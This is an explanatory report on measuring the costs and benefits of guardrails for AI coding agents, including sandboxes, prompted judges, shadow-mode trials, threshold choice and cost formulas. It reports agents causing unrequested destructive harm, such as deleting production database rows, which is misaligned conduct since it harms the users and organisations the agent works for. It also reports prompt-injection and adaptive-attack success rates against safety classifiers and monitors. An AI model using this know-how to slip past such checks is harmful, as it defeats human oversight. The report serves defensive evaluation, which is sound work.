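### Sandboxes and prompted judges

Most of the work of maintaining a sandbox comes from exceptions. In Codex, for example, installing a package or fetching a web page requires either an approval prompt or a new exception. Anthropic notes that anything needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An administrator who keeps adding exceptions to stop the prompts may gradually remove much of the protection.

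A prompted judge takes less work to set up. Anthropic's auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and customers can edit these, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. By default it trusts only the code repository in use, so a company probably has to add its own storage and internal services to avoid false blocks.

The customers in Vorwerck's account describe little tuning. Garner Health had kept lists of approved commands by hand. A manager there made one adjustment, so that the agent could not message other people without approval. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro had been building a similar reviewer and dropped the project when auto mode came out. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so their experience may be better than average.

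The vendor does much of the remaining work. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo retested it on the shared attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

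On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would miss 60 of those and about 18 others, for a total of 78 misses. Anyone who retested only the 120 earlier misses would count 60 and overlook the 18 new ones. Each round of hardening therefore requires testing on old attacks as well as new ones. It also requires measuring false blocks again, and Anthropic doesn't report that measurement for this exercise.

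This work is ongoing because attackers and products keep changing. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with Codex used the versions available in mid-July. By the time it appeared in August, OpenAI had released a new Auto-review that could change the results. A customer who relies on a vendor's judge avoids the hardening work but has to find out when the judge changes and whether it still suits their tasks.

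### Evidence from intrusion detection

Research on agents rarely reports how many hours upkeep takes. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (November 2026) calls for studies that follow repairs and upgrades and measure the maintainers' effort. It mentions a four-month pilot of an evaluation tool that led to 14 changes to an agent, or 3.5 a month, but the agent was still under development and the survey doesn't say how many hours the changes took.

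Network security has a longer record. An intrusion-detection system compares network traffic with thousands of written rules and raises an alert when one matches. Vermeer and van Eeten studied sets of such rules that had produced more than 62 million alerts and 150,000 investigations. About 0.5 percent of the rules caused over 80 percent of the alerts and investigations, and the vast majority never raised an alert. Analysts labelled 16 percent of the investigations, or about 24,000, as false alarms.

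People rarely edited these rules, and most never changed. Counting edits would therefore suggest almost no upkeep, even though analysts were handling thousands of false alarms. The owner of an agent guardrail should also record which rule caused each block, because correcting a few rules may remove most of the work.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that the design of a rule strongly affects this workload. Rules written to match a general characteristic, in the hope of catching more attacks, created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts, as did rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. *Alert Alchemy*, which interviewed 17 professionals, found that the number of false positives was one of the main factors in how teams manage their rules.

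The comparison with agents is imperfect because companies buy many intrusion-detection rules ready-made, while an agent's rules often depend on its owner's tools and policies. Agent rules may therefore need more frequent edits.

### Six measures of human work

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Prompts per task | Count the guardrail's questions, and list sessions with checks bypassed separately |
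| Minutes per prompt | Time the user from opening the prompt to answering it |
| Hours per new tool | Add up all departments' time, including testing |
| Policy edits per month | Count them in the version history, with the reason for each |
| Time to correct a false block | Record staff time, and the days from complaint to working fix |
| Cost of re-testing after a model update | Add the running costs to the hours spent reading logs |

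OpenAI already tracks some related figures. Trębacz and colleagues list the share of actions sent for review, user overrides and the commands the reviewer flags most often.

The time a user spends answering a prompt should be measured separately from the time the agent waits for the answer. One of the Nuro agents in Vorwerck's account worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. If it had stopped for approval at 10:05 and waited until morning, the user might have needed only ten seconds to answer, but the company would have lost the night's work.

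Re-testing a guardrail with a paired comparison takes 1,960 tasks to detect a 2-point loss if 10 percent of tasks have different outcomes with and without the guardrail. Testing a new agent model requires a new unguarded baseline, so each task runs twice, for a total of 3,920 runs, or USD 3,920 at USD 1 each. About 196 tasks will have different outcomes, and reading their logs takes about 16 hours at five minutes per task. A company can save time by reading only a sample of the logs, but its explanation of the losses will be less certain.

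The following invented example puts the measures together for a company with either 2,000 or 200 agent tasks a month:

| Monthly work | 2,000 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 prompts per task, 30 seconds each | 12.5 h | 1.3 h |
| 1 false block per 100 tasks that needs a person for 20 minutes | 6.7 h | 0.7 h |
| Three new tools, 4 hours each | 12 h | 12 h |
| Ten policy edits, 30 minutes each | 5 h | 5 h |
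| Re-testing, 16 hours every two months | 8 h | 8 h |
| Total | 44.2 h | 26.9 h |
| Per task | 1.3 min | 8.1 min |

With 200 tasks, the human work per task is six times as high, because 25 of the hours don't depend on how much the agent is used. A small company may therefore do better with a guardrail that a vendor maintains, even if its staff have to answer more questions.

Prompts per task and minutes per prompt both look excellent when people click "allow" without reading. To detect this, a company can occasionally show a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did, make sure approving it does nothing, and record how many people refuse. It should also test legitimate requests, because someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the fake ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a model for such a test. Eighty volunteers each decided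 on 12 safe or unsafe requests using one of four approval screens, and the study examined their decisions, time, workload and understanding of the request.

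## Trying the guardrail on live traffic

Benchmarks and test attacks can show whether a guardrail is worth trying, but only live use shows how it affects an organisation's own users and tasks. Running the trial in steps is safest, because a bad guardrail then disrupts little work before someone notices.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How often the guardrail would block, and how long its checks take | Whether the agent would have recovered or lost the task |
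| Labelling would-be blocks | How many of them are wrong | Dangerous calls the guardrail allowed, unless the sample includes allowed calls |
| Choosing a threshold | How false blocks trade off against missed test attacks | How the setting will do against new attacks |
| Enforcing for a random share | Lost tasks, recoveries, added time and users who switch it off | Protection against rare attacks |
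| Widening | Delays under heavier load and problems in new teams | The effect on task completion, once everyone has the guardrail |
| Rehearsing the way back | How long it takes to restore the old set-up | Whether that will work in a failure nobody rehearsed |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the guardrail checks real tool calls and records its decisions, but every call goes ahead. AWS lets customers put a whole set of policies or a single policy into a log-only mode. Testing only the new policy this way is safer because the existing ones stay in force.

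Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new classifier in shadow mode on Claude's traffic for a month. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. The new classifier passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a more expensive second stage, a figure that helps predict the running cost.

That classifier looks for attempts to get weapons information from a chatbot. An agent's calls depend on each other, so its shadow record becomes unreliable after the first would-be block in a task. For example, if an agent deletes a folder in shadow mode when the guardrail would have stopped it, the guardrail may also object to the next ten calls. If the guardrail had blocked the deletion, the agent might have asked the user and made none of those calls, or tried the deletion three more times. The number of tasks with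 at least one would-be block is therefore more reliable than the total number of would-be blocks.

Shadow mode also measures the delay on the owner's machines, which may be far longer than the design target. According to *Latency and deployment modes*, the documentation for the guardrail library AgentGuard, the target was for 95 percent of checks to finish within 15 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile on an ordinary processor is 2 to 3 seconds.

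A guardrail that blocks nothing can still do damage, because its checks use computing power. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a firewall rule that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, released worldwide in "simulate" mode. A badly written pattern in the rule used up the processors that handled web traffic, and the service went down for 27 minutes. A guardrail should therefore start on a small part of the traffic, even in shadow mode.

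### Labelling the would-be blocks

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for Uber's customer-facing agents. To find its errors, they have a stronger model judge each interaction against the agent's permitted uses, without showing it the guardrail's decision. People then make the final decision on the cases where the two disagree and on a sample of those where they agree. The researchers keep the examples that prompt changes to the guardrail separate from the ones they use to test it.

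Pal and colleagues report that in production, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1 percent of legitimate interactions and misses less than 2 percent of the interactions it should stop. It checks customers' requests and the agents' final replies, but not tool calls. Another 2.1 percent of prompts are too long for the guardrail, which rejects them without checking them. If those customers get no answer, the length limit may prevent more legitimate work than the false blocks do.

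At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many denials were correct. If each session had about 26 checked calls, auto mode's published false-block rate of 0.4 percent would be enough to produce a denial in about 10 percent of sessions.

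A few labels can be enough to find a recurring mistake. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a monitor that checks an agent system's reports for invented content. On its first live run in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources as repetitive filler. It would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the next 26 days.

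Wu also wrote down the conditions for leaving shadow mode before reading the shadow data, because people who build a detector usually want to release it. The monitor could have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and needed either one confirmed catch or a clean record. It qualified with a clean record and then raised no alarms in 12 days of enforcement, so Wu reports its precision as undefined. Test attacks are the only way to tell whether a guardrail that raises no alarms is accurate or useless.

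### Choosing a threshold

Many guardrails give each call a risk score and block calls above a threshold. If the log contains the scores, one shadow run is enough to compare several thresholds.

In this invented example, a company runs a guardrail in shadow mode on 5,000 tasks. For each setting, staff label the first block the guardrail would have made in each task. Because real attacks are rare, the company also runs 200 test attacks in a separate environment. It decided beforehand to accept false blocks in at most 5 percent of tasks and misses on at most 10 percent of test attacks.

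| Setting | Tasks with a would-be block | Labelled false | Share of all tasks | Missed test attacks | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at 50 or above | 900 | 870 | 17.4% | 6 (3%) | No |
| Block at 70 or above | 200 | 180 | 3.6% | 16 (8%) | Yes |
| Block at 90 or above | 60 | 45 | 0.9% | 44 (22%) | No |

Only the threshold of 70 meets both limits. The 95 percent interval for its share of tasks with a false block is about 3.1 to 4.1 percent, which is below the limit of 5. But the interval for missed attacks is about 5 to 13 percent, so the true miss rate could be above the limit of 10. If the guardrail kept missing 8 percent, the company would need about 700 test attacks to rule out a rate above 10. The company should also check the chosen threshold on a later week of traffic, because a setting picked as the best of several tends to look slightly better than it is.

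### Enforcing for a random share

The shadow run in the example recorded 180 tasks with a false block, but the agent might have completed most of them another way if the blocks had been enforced. To find out, the company has to enforce the guardrail for a random share of users or tasks and leave the rest in shadow mode. Assigning by task gives more independent comparisons, while assigning by user also shows whether people change how they work or turn the guardrail off.

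A before-and-after comparison is easier but much weaker. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) compares 101 task records from the four days before a guardrail went live with 246 from after. The paper acknowledges that the mix of tasks may have changed, the user may have adapted, and other parts of the system may have improved. Comparing the 193 later tasks where a rule fired with the 53 where none did would not solve the problem, because rules may fire mostly on tasks that are already going wrong.

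Live trials need many tasks, because each real task runs only once and so cannot serve as its own comparison. If p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with the guardrail, and δ is the difference between them, the number of tasks needed in each group is about

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ δ²

To detect a fall from 80 to 79 percent, that is about 25,600 tasks per group.

The company needs far fewer tasks if it compares only those in which the guardrail blocked something or, in the shadow group, would have. At a threshold of 70, these make up 4 percent of all tasks. If blocks caused the whole 1-point loss, completion among these tasks would fall by 25 points, say from 80 to 55 percent. Detecting this takes about 51 such tasks per group, or roughly 1,280 tasks in total per group. The comparison is fair because the two groups get the same treatment until the first block, apart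 from any delay. It does not detect tasks lost to that delay.

Random assignment helps only if people stay in the trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more and more developers declined to join its study of AI coding tools because they didn't want to work without AI. METR believes this made its estimate of the tools' benefit too low. In a guardrail trial, the people whose work suffers most may be the first to switch the guardrail off. The analysis should keep them in the group they started in and report the switching off as one of the trial's findings.

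### Widening and keeping a way back

A guardrail that is fast enough when deployed to 5 percent of users may be too slow when deployed to all of them. In Pal and colleagues' load test on a single processor, the median delay stayed at or below about 25 milliseconds as traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests per second. But the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, exceeding their target of 100.

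*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes testing different settings by team, user group or environment. If a company extends a guardrail to its teams in random order, the rollout can also produce more evidence, because the teams still waiting serve as a comparison group.

At every step, the owner needs a quick way to restore the previous set-up, which should normally be the old guardrail or manual approval, not an unguarded agent. Uber's system keeps a fixed snapshot of each policy version, so staff can stop a rollout and reinstate the previous one.

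Cloudflare's outages show why staff should rehearse turning a guardrail off. In 2019, its staff took five minutes to turn off the firewall after someone proposed it, partly because the outage had also disabled their login system. In December 2025, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* recounts, the company caused a 25-minute outage affecting 28 percent of its web traffic when it used a global kill switch on an internal testing tool. Cloudflare says the switch was meant to disable misbehaving rules quickly.

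Switching from shadow mode to enforcement may also have no effect. Before turning on enforcement, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode. After that repair, reports from the first day of enforcement listed alarms as affecting quality scores, but the software added the alarms too late to change any score. A simple test is to send a harmless call that the guardrail must block, before and after each change of mode.

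### Stopping after repeated denials

Auto mode's limit is 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, counted within a single request. At a denial rate of 1 percent, 50 reviews contain an average of 0.5 denials, so scattered false blocks will almost never stop Codex, but in auto mode they add up over a long session.

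Retries need a limit because each one gives a hijacked agent another chance. If a guardrail caught 83 percent of dangerous calls and attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would get through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for a single attempt. Real attempts are less independent, since a guardrail will often make the same decision about similar calls. A trial should count how often the limit stops a legitimate task, because a very low limit ends tasks that the agent could have recovered.

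### Two claims about auto mode in use

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode may have caused none of this difference, because these users chose to turn it on and may have already been shipping more. Suppose heavy users ship 20 pull requests a month and light users ship 10, with or without auto mode. If two-thirds of auto mode users but only one-third of other users are heavy users, auto mode users average 16.7 pull requests and the others 13.3, a difference of 25 percent.

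Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with other users or with their own earlier output. If it used earlier output, better models or growing experience with the tool could explain some of the gain. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. Removing interruptions probably does increase output. To measure the increase, a company could make auto mode the default for a random half of its teams.

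The other claim is that severe harm the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode sessions than in manually approved ones. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as at least a 7. Unrequested harm at that level appeared in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones.

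These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions and 300 of every 100,000 manual ones. Then 24 auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be harmful, compared with 19 manual ones, so auto mode would look worse. The order reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

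The two groups also do different work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore have more chances to do serious damage, but auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give them more chances too. The result agrees with the tester study, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands, but it does not show how much harm auto mode prevents.

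### Signs of trouble after release

Besides reviews and overrides, Trębacz and colleagues track how many requests Codex's reviewer rejects and how much delay it adds. Each of these figures can change for harmless reasons, so the owner has to look at the underlying cases.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides rise | More false blocks, or users approving without reading | Label a sample of the overridden calls |
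| Users leave the guarded mode | Frustration, or extra care with sensitive work | Whether they switch to a looser or a stricter mode |
| One tool causes repeated blocks | A missing rule, a change in the tool, or an attack | Compare the blocked calls with the tool's recent changes |
| The block rate changes after a model update | The agent works differently, or the guardrail's scores have shifted | Rerun stored legitimate tasks and test attacks |

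Overrides are especially useful if the software records exactly what the user approved. In Codex, a user can select a denied action and allow one retry, which the reviewer still checks and may deny again. Each override therefore identifies a call that somebody considered wrongly blocked. OpenAI also reports timeouts separately from denials, so an overloaded reviewer doesn't inflate the denial count.

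A model update can make a guardrail's threshold unsuitable even if the guardrail itself hasn't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which makes the guardrail more permissive than its owner intended.

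The classifiers' AUC changed by at most 0.0058. An update that raises all scores equally leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1 percent of them. This returned the average false-positive rate almost exactly to its target. But the owner needs to protect the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 with harmful prompts that had very high scores, the reset threshold rose so far that the classifiers caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts. The owner should therefore rerun both the test attacks and the legitimate tasks after any reset.

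## Weighing the costs against the harm prevented

Lost tasks, seconds, tokens and staff hours have no common unit, so nobody can add them up or compare them with the attacks a guardrail prevents. Converting everything to money per month solves this and shows which assumptions determine the result.

### The input sheet

Security evaluators have done this for other defences. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), for example, proposed a framework that expresses the costs of resources, labour and attacks in dollars. The inputs for an agent guardrail fit in a one-page table. The values in the last column are invented.

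| Input | Unit and denominator | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (N) | Tasks per month | Usage records | 100,000 |
| Attack frequency (a) | Attacks per task | Incident records, labelled live traffic | 1 per 10,000 |
| ASR without the guardrail (s₀) | Successes per attack | Adaptive attacks on the unguarded agent | 20% |
| ASR with the guardrail (s₁) | Successes per attack | Adaptive attacks on the guarded agent | 2% |
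| Loss per successful attack (L) | USD per success | Past incidents, repair estimates | 50,000 |
| Benign completion without the guardrail (u₀) | Completed per legitimate task | Paired comparison or live trial | 80% |
| Benign completion with the guardrail (u₁) | Completed per legitimate task | Same comparison | 78% |
| Value of a completed task (V) | USD per task | Cost of having a person do it | 5 |
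| Delay | Seconds per task | Timed runs | 4, at USD 30 an hour |
| Computing | USD per task | Calls and tokens at current prices | 0.01 |
| Approvals | Minutes per task | Timed prompts | None |
| Upkeep | Staff hours per month | Time records | 40, at USD 100 an hour |

The attack frequency and the ASR must use the same definition of an attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. A company that counts a hundred attempts by one attacker as a single attack should use the 63 percent figure. If it used 4.7 percent, it would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of about 13.

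### Calculating the net benefit

The monthly net benefit is the harm prevented minus the costs:

Net benefit = N·a·(s₀ − s₁)·L − [N·(u₀ − u₁)·V + waiting + computing + upkeep]

N·a is the number of attacks in a month, and s₀ − s₁ is the share of them that would have succeeded without the guardrail but now fail. Multiplying these together and then by L gives the prevented loss. N·(u₀ − u₁) is the number of lost tasks, and V is the value of each one. Waiting is the added delay multiplied by the price of the user's time, and upkeep includes all other human work, such as approvals. The completion rates u₀ and u₁ are for benign tasks because almost all real tasks contain no attack.

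In the example, there are 10 attacks a month:

| Item | Calculation | USD per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 10 × 0.18 × 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Lost tasks | 100,000 × 0.02 × 5 | 10,000 |
| Waiting | 100,000 × 4 seconds = 111 hours, × 30 | 3,333 |
| Computing | 100,000 × 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Upkeep | 40 × 100 | 4,000 |
| Total cost | | 18,333 |
| Net benefit | 90,000 − 18,333 | 71,667 |

Suppose that the 2 percent ASR came from a fixed set of old attacks and that adaptive attacks succeed 15 percent of the time. Suppose also that the company's tasks are less predictable than the benchmark's, so the guardrail lowers task completion by 5 points instead of 2. The prevented harm falls to 10 × 0.05 × 50,000, or USD 25,000. Lost tasks now also cost USD 25,000, which brings the total cost to USD 33,333. The company loses USD 8,333 a month by using the guardrail.

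Neither change would produce a loss alone:

| Net benefit per month | 2 points of completion lost | 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of 2% with the guardrail | USD 71,667 | USD 56,667 |
| ASR of 15% with the guardrail | USD 6,667 | −USD 8,333 |

Approvals could also change the result. If the guardrail asked 0.75 questions per task and users took 30 seconds to answer each one, they would spend 625 hours a month on approvals. At USD 30 an hour, that time would cost USD 18,750, more than all the other costs together.

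### Counting each false block once

A false block can cause a failed task or a delay, and the formula has a term for each, so it is easy to count the same block twice. The outcome of the task should decide which term applies. If the agent recovers and finishes, only the extra time and computing count. If the agent fails a task it would otherwise have completed, the block counts as a loss of V.

Suppose the guardrail falsely blocks the agent in 4,000 of the example's 100,000 tasks. The agent recovers in half of them, taking 40 extra seconds each time, and fails the other half. The 2,000 failed tasks cost USD 10,000, at USD 5 each. The 2,000 recoveries take about 22 hours in total, worth USD 667, which is already included in the USD 3,333 for waiting. Charging USD 5 for every task with a false block would overstate the cost by USD 10,000, because the agent finished half of those tasks.

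V should include the time the user loses before finding out that the agent has failed. The waiting term then counts no added delay for lost tasks, but the computing term covers every run because the provider bills for failed runs too.

Counting lost tasks as zero delay also avoids treating runs that end early as time saved. *CAITLYN* (2026), which tests a guardrail that updates itself against new attacks, reports that its timings combine the time the guardrail adds with the time not spent when runs end early.

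Staff time should be counted just as carefully. If an employee spends 20 minutes getting a blocked task finished, those minutes count as upkeep and the task counts as completed.

### Break-even values

A company may have no good estimate of how often attackers target its agent. It can still calculate the attack frequency at which the guardrail pays for itself, by setting the net benefit to zero:

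Break-even frequency = total cost ÷ [N × (s₀ − s₁) × L]

In the example, that is 18,333 ÷ (100,000 × 0.18 × 50,000), or about one attack per 49,000 tasks. The company then only has to judge whether attacks are more common than that.

By the rule of three, the company would have to examine about 147,000 tasks without finding an attack to show that attacks are less common.

The same method works for every other input. Each value below would bring the net benefit to zero if the rest of the scenario stayed the same:

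| Input | Break-even, first scenario | Break-even, adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Attack frequency | 1 per 49,000 tasks | 1 per 7,500 tasks |
| Loss per successful attack | USD 10,185 | USD 66,667 |
| ASR with the guardrail | 16.3% | 13.3% |
| Completion lost | 16.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Value of a completed task | USD 40.83 | USD 3.33 |

In the first scenario, any one of these five inputs could be wrong by a factor of four without changing the decision, provided everything else is right. The ASR without the guardrail has less room for error. If it were 5 percent instead of 20, the guardrail would prevent only USD 15,000 of harm, less than it costs. In the adverse scenario, smaller errors could change the decision. If a task were worth USD 3 instead of USD 5, the guardrail would pay for itself.

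Published break-even figures can leave out a large cost, that of wrongly refusing queries. *CivicShield* (2026) calculates that a set of defences for government chatbots adds USD 1,100 to 5,500 a month in running costs at 100,000 queries a month. If each incident costs USD 10,000, the defences break even by preventing one every 2 to 9 months. That calculation includes only the extra cost of processing each query. If the defences also wrongly refused 1 percent of queries, at a cost of USD 1 each, the cheapest version would have to prevent an incident every 5 months instead of every 9.

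According to the paper, this threshold is easy to meet because attacks on undefended systems have succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. That doesn't follow, because ASR measures the share of attempts that succeed, not the number of attempts, and even a highly vulnerable chatbot has no incidents if nobody attacks it.

### PIGuard and the unguarded model

Testing on a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate the harm a guardrail prevents, because real attackers change what doesn't work. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier research on twelve published defences, most with reported ASRs near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time. Estimates of a guardrail's benefit should therefore use the ASR under adaptive attack.

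In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a program adapts to each guarded agent. They used 389 attack cases from 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, messaging and travel. They set up one of the defences, a small classifier called PIGuard, to score each sentence of a tool result and remove those that look like injections before the agent reads the rest.

Their test of PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro shows that a guardrail can reduce the attack success rate to zero and still not be worth deploying. The fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time without a guardrail and never succeeded with PIGuard. But benign completion fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, or from 51 tasks to 31. The adaptive attacks then succeeded against PIGuard in 8.2 percent of all cases and 13.2 percent of banking cases, both higher than the fixed attacks' rates against the unguarded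 agent.

The two rates come from different attacks, so they don't show that PIGuard made the agent less secure. Adaptive attacks may also succeed more often than fixed ones on the unguarded agent. A fair estimate of the benefit uses adaptive attacks on the agent with and without PIGuard.

PIGuard is hard to justify on this model, even with a very generous estimate of its benefit. If it reduced the ASR from 10 percent to zero, then at the example's values of USD 50,000 per successful attack and USD 5 per task, it would save USD 5,000 per attempted attack, while the lost completion would cost USD 1.76 per task. It would break even at about one attempted attack per 2,850 tasks, before counting any other cost. If it reduced the ASR by only 2 points, it would need one per 570 tasks to break even.

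Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard on five other models. The ASRs below are the higher of the fixed and adaptive rates, since an attacker can use whichever works better. The last column again counts only lost tasks as a cost:

| Agent model | ASR without PIGuard | ASR with PIGuard | Completion without | Completion with | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 1 per 13,000 tasks |
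| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% | 1 per 15,000 tasks |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% | 1 per 2,800 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% | 1 per 1,200 tasks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% | 1 per 440 tasks |

PIGuard lowered completion by at least 22 points on every model, but the harm it could prevent depended on how often attacks succeeded against the unguarded model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, even a perfect guardrail could lower the attack success rate by only 1.8 points. A guardrail worth using on a vulnerable model may therefore not be worth using after an upgrade to a more resistant one.

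A newer or larger model isn't always harder to attack. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that the stronger ones followed planted instructions more often, so the owner has to measure s₀ again for each new model.

These results come from single runs, and the last row of the table reflects a difference of four successful attacks (7 versus 3). The adaptive rates are also not upper limits, since giving the attacks twice as many rounds to adapt raised the ASR with PIGuard on GPT-4o mini from 28.0 to 30.8 percent.

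The company's mix of tasks matters too. On the same model, adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user's request fully specified the task and 54.2 percent when it left the choice of action to outside text. However, only four of the 57 tasks were of the second kind.

Adaptive attacks don't always work better than fixed ones. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, their handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, against 4.2 percent for fixed attacks. They used only one adaptive template, so a better one might succeed more often. In tests by Ma and colleagues on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent limited the attack success rate to 4.6 percent with a completion rate of 78.9 percent, better than PIGuard on both measures.

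### Expected cost, fixed requirements and frontiers

The net-benefit formula is a form of expected-cost analysis, which researchers developed for intrusion detectors long before agents existed. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that a buyer should choose the detector with the lowest expected cost. If staff respond to every alarm and to nothing else, the expected cost per network session is

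(1 − p)·α + C·p·β

where p is the share of sessions that are intrusions, α is the false-alarm rate and β is the miss rate. C is the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of a false alarm, so the result is in units of one false alarm.

One example uses data from a 1998 test with 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, and assumes that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. If a detector catches 72 percent of intrusions and raises false alarms in 0.015 percent of normal sessions, the expected cost per session is about 0.009 times the cost of one false alarm, and almost all of it comes from missed intrusions.

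The method also shows when a detector isn't worth using. With the same cost ratio, staff should ignore its alarms if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than one in 140 is. For an agent, the equivalent choices are to turn off the guardrail or remove the dangerous tool.

The same reasoning applies to a single warning. Trębacz and colleagues aim for their code reviewer to report findings that maximise

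P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A guardrail can be worth using even when most of its blocks are wrong. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, auto mode's published error rates imply about 48 false blocks for every correct one. If nobody has to verify the blocks, they prevent more harm than they cause as long as a dangerous call does more than about 48 times as much damage as a false block.

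A buyer can set a fixed security requirement and choose the cheapest guardrail that meets it, instead of minimising expected cost. This suits a company whose contract or regulator sets a limit, or one that can't put a price on the loss. Ulvila and Gaffney reject fixed goals as a way to rate detectors, because a goal doesn't reflect how common attacks are or what mistakes cost.

A limit can apply to false alarms instead. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The operator chooses what share of normal sensor readings the guardrail may refer to a person. In tests with a target of 5 percent, it referred 2.7 percent.

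A third approach leaves the costs in their own units and discards only the dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining options form the frontier, and the buyer chooses among them.

The results of Xu and colleagues show how the three approaches can lead to different choices. The completion rates and ASRs below are averages over their 15 models, with a fixed attack. The other columns apply the example's values of USD 5 per task and USD 50,000 per successful attack, and give the cost of lost tasks and successful attacks per 1,000 tasks:

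| Guardrail | Benign completion | ASR | 1 attack per 10,000 tasks | 1 per 5,000 | 1 per 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | USD 833 | USD 1,666 | USD 2,777 | USD 8,330 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | USD 1,023 | USD 1,265 | USD 1,588 | USD 3,205 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | USD 1,121 | USD 1,277 | USD 1,485 | USD 2,525 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | USD 1,262 | USD 1,339 | USD 1,442 | USD 1,955 |
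| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | USD 1,732 | USD 1,739 | USD 1,748 | USD 1,795 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0.00% | USD 1,565 | USD 1,565 | USD 1,565 | USD 1,565 |

At one attack per 10,000 tasks, the cheapest option is to have no guardrail. As attacks become more common, the cheapest option becomes Progent, then DRIFT, and finally CapLite. A buyer with a fixed limit of 1 percent ASR would choose CapLite at every frequency. At one attack per 10,000 tasks, that choice costs USD 732 more per 1,000 tasks than having no guardrail.

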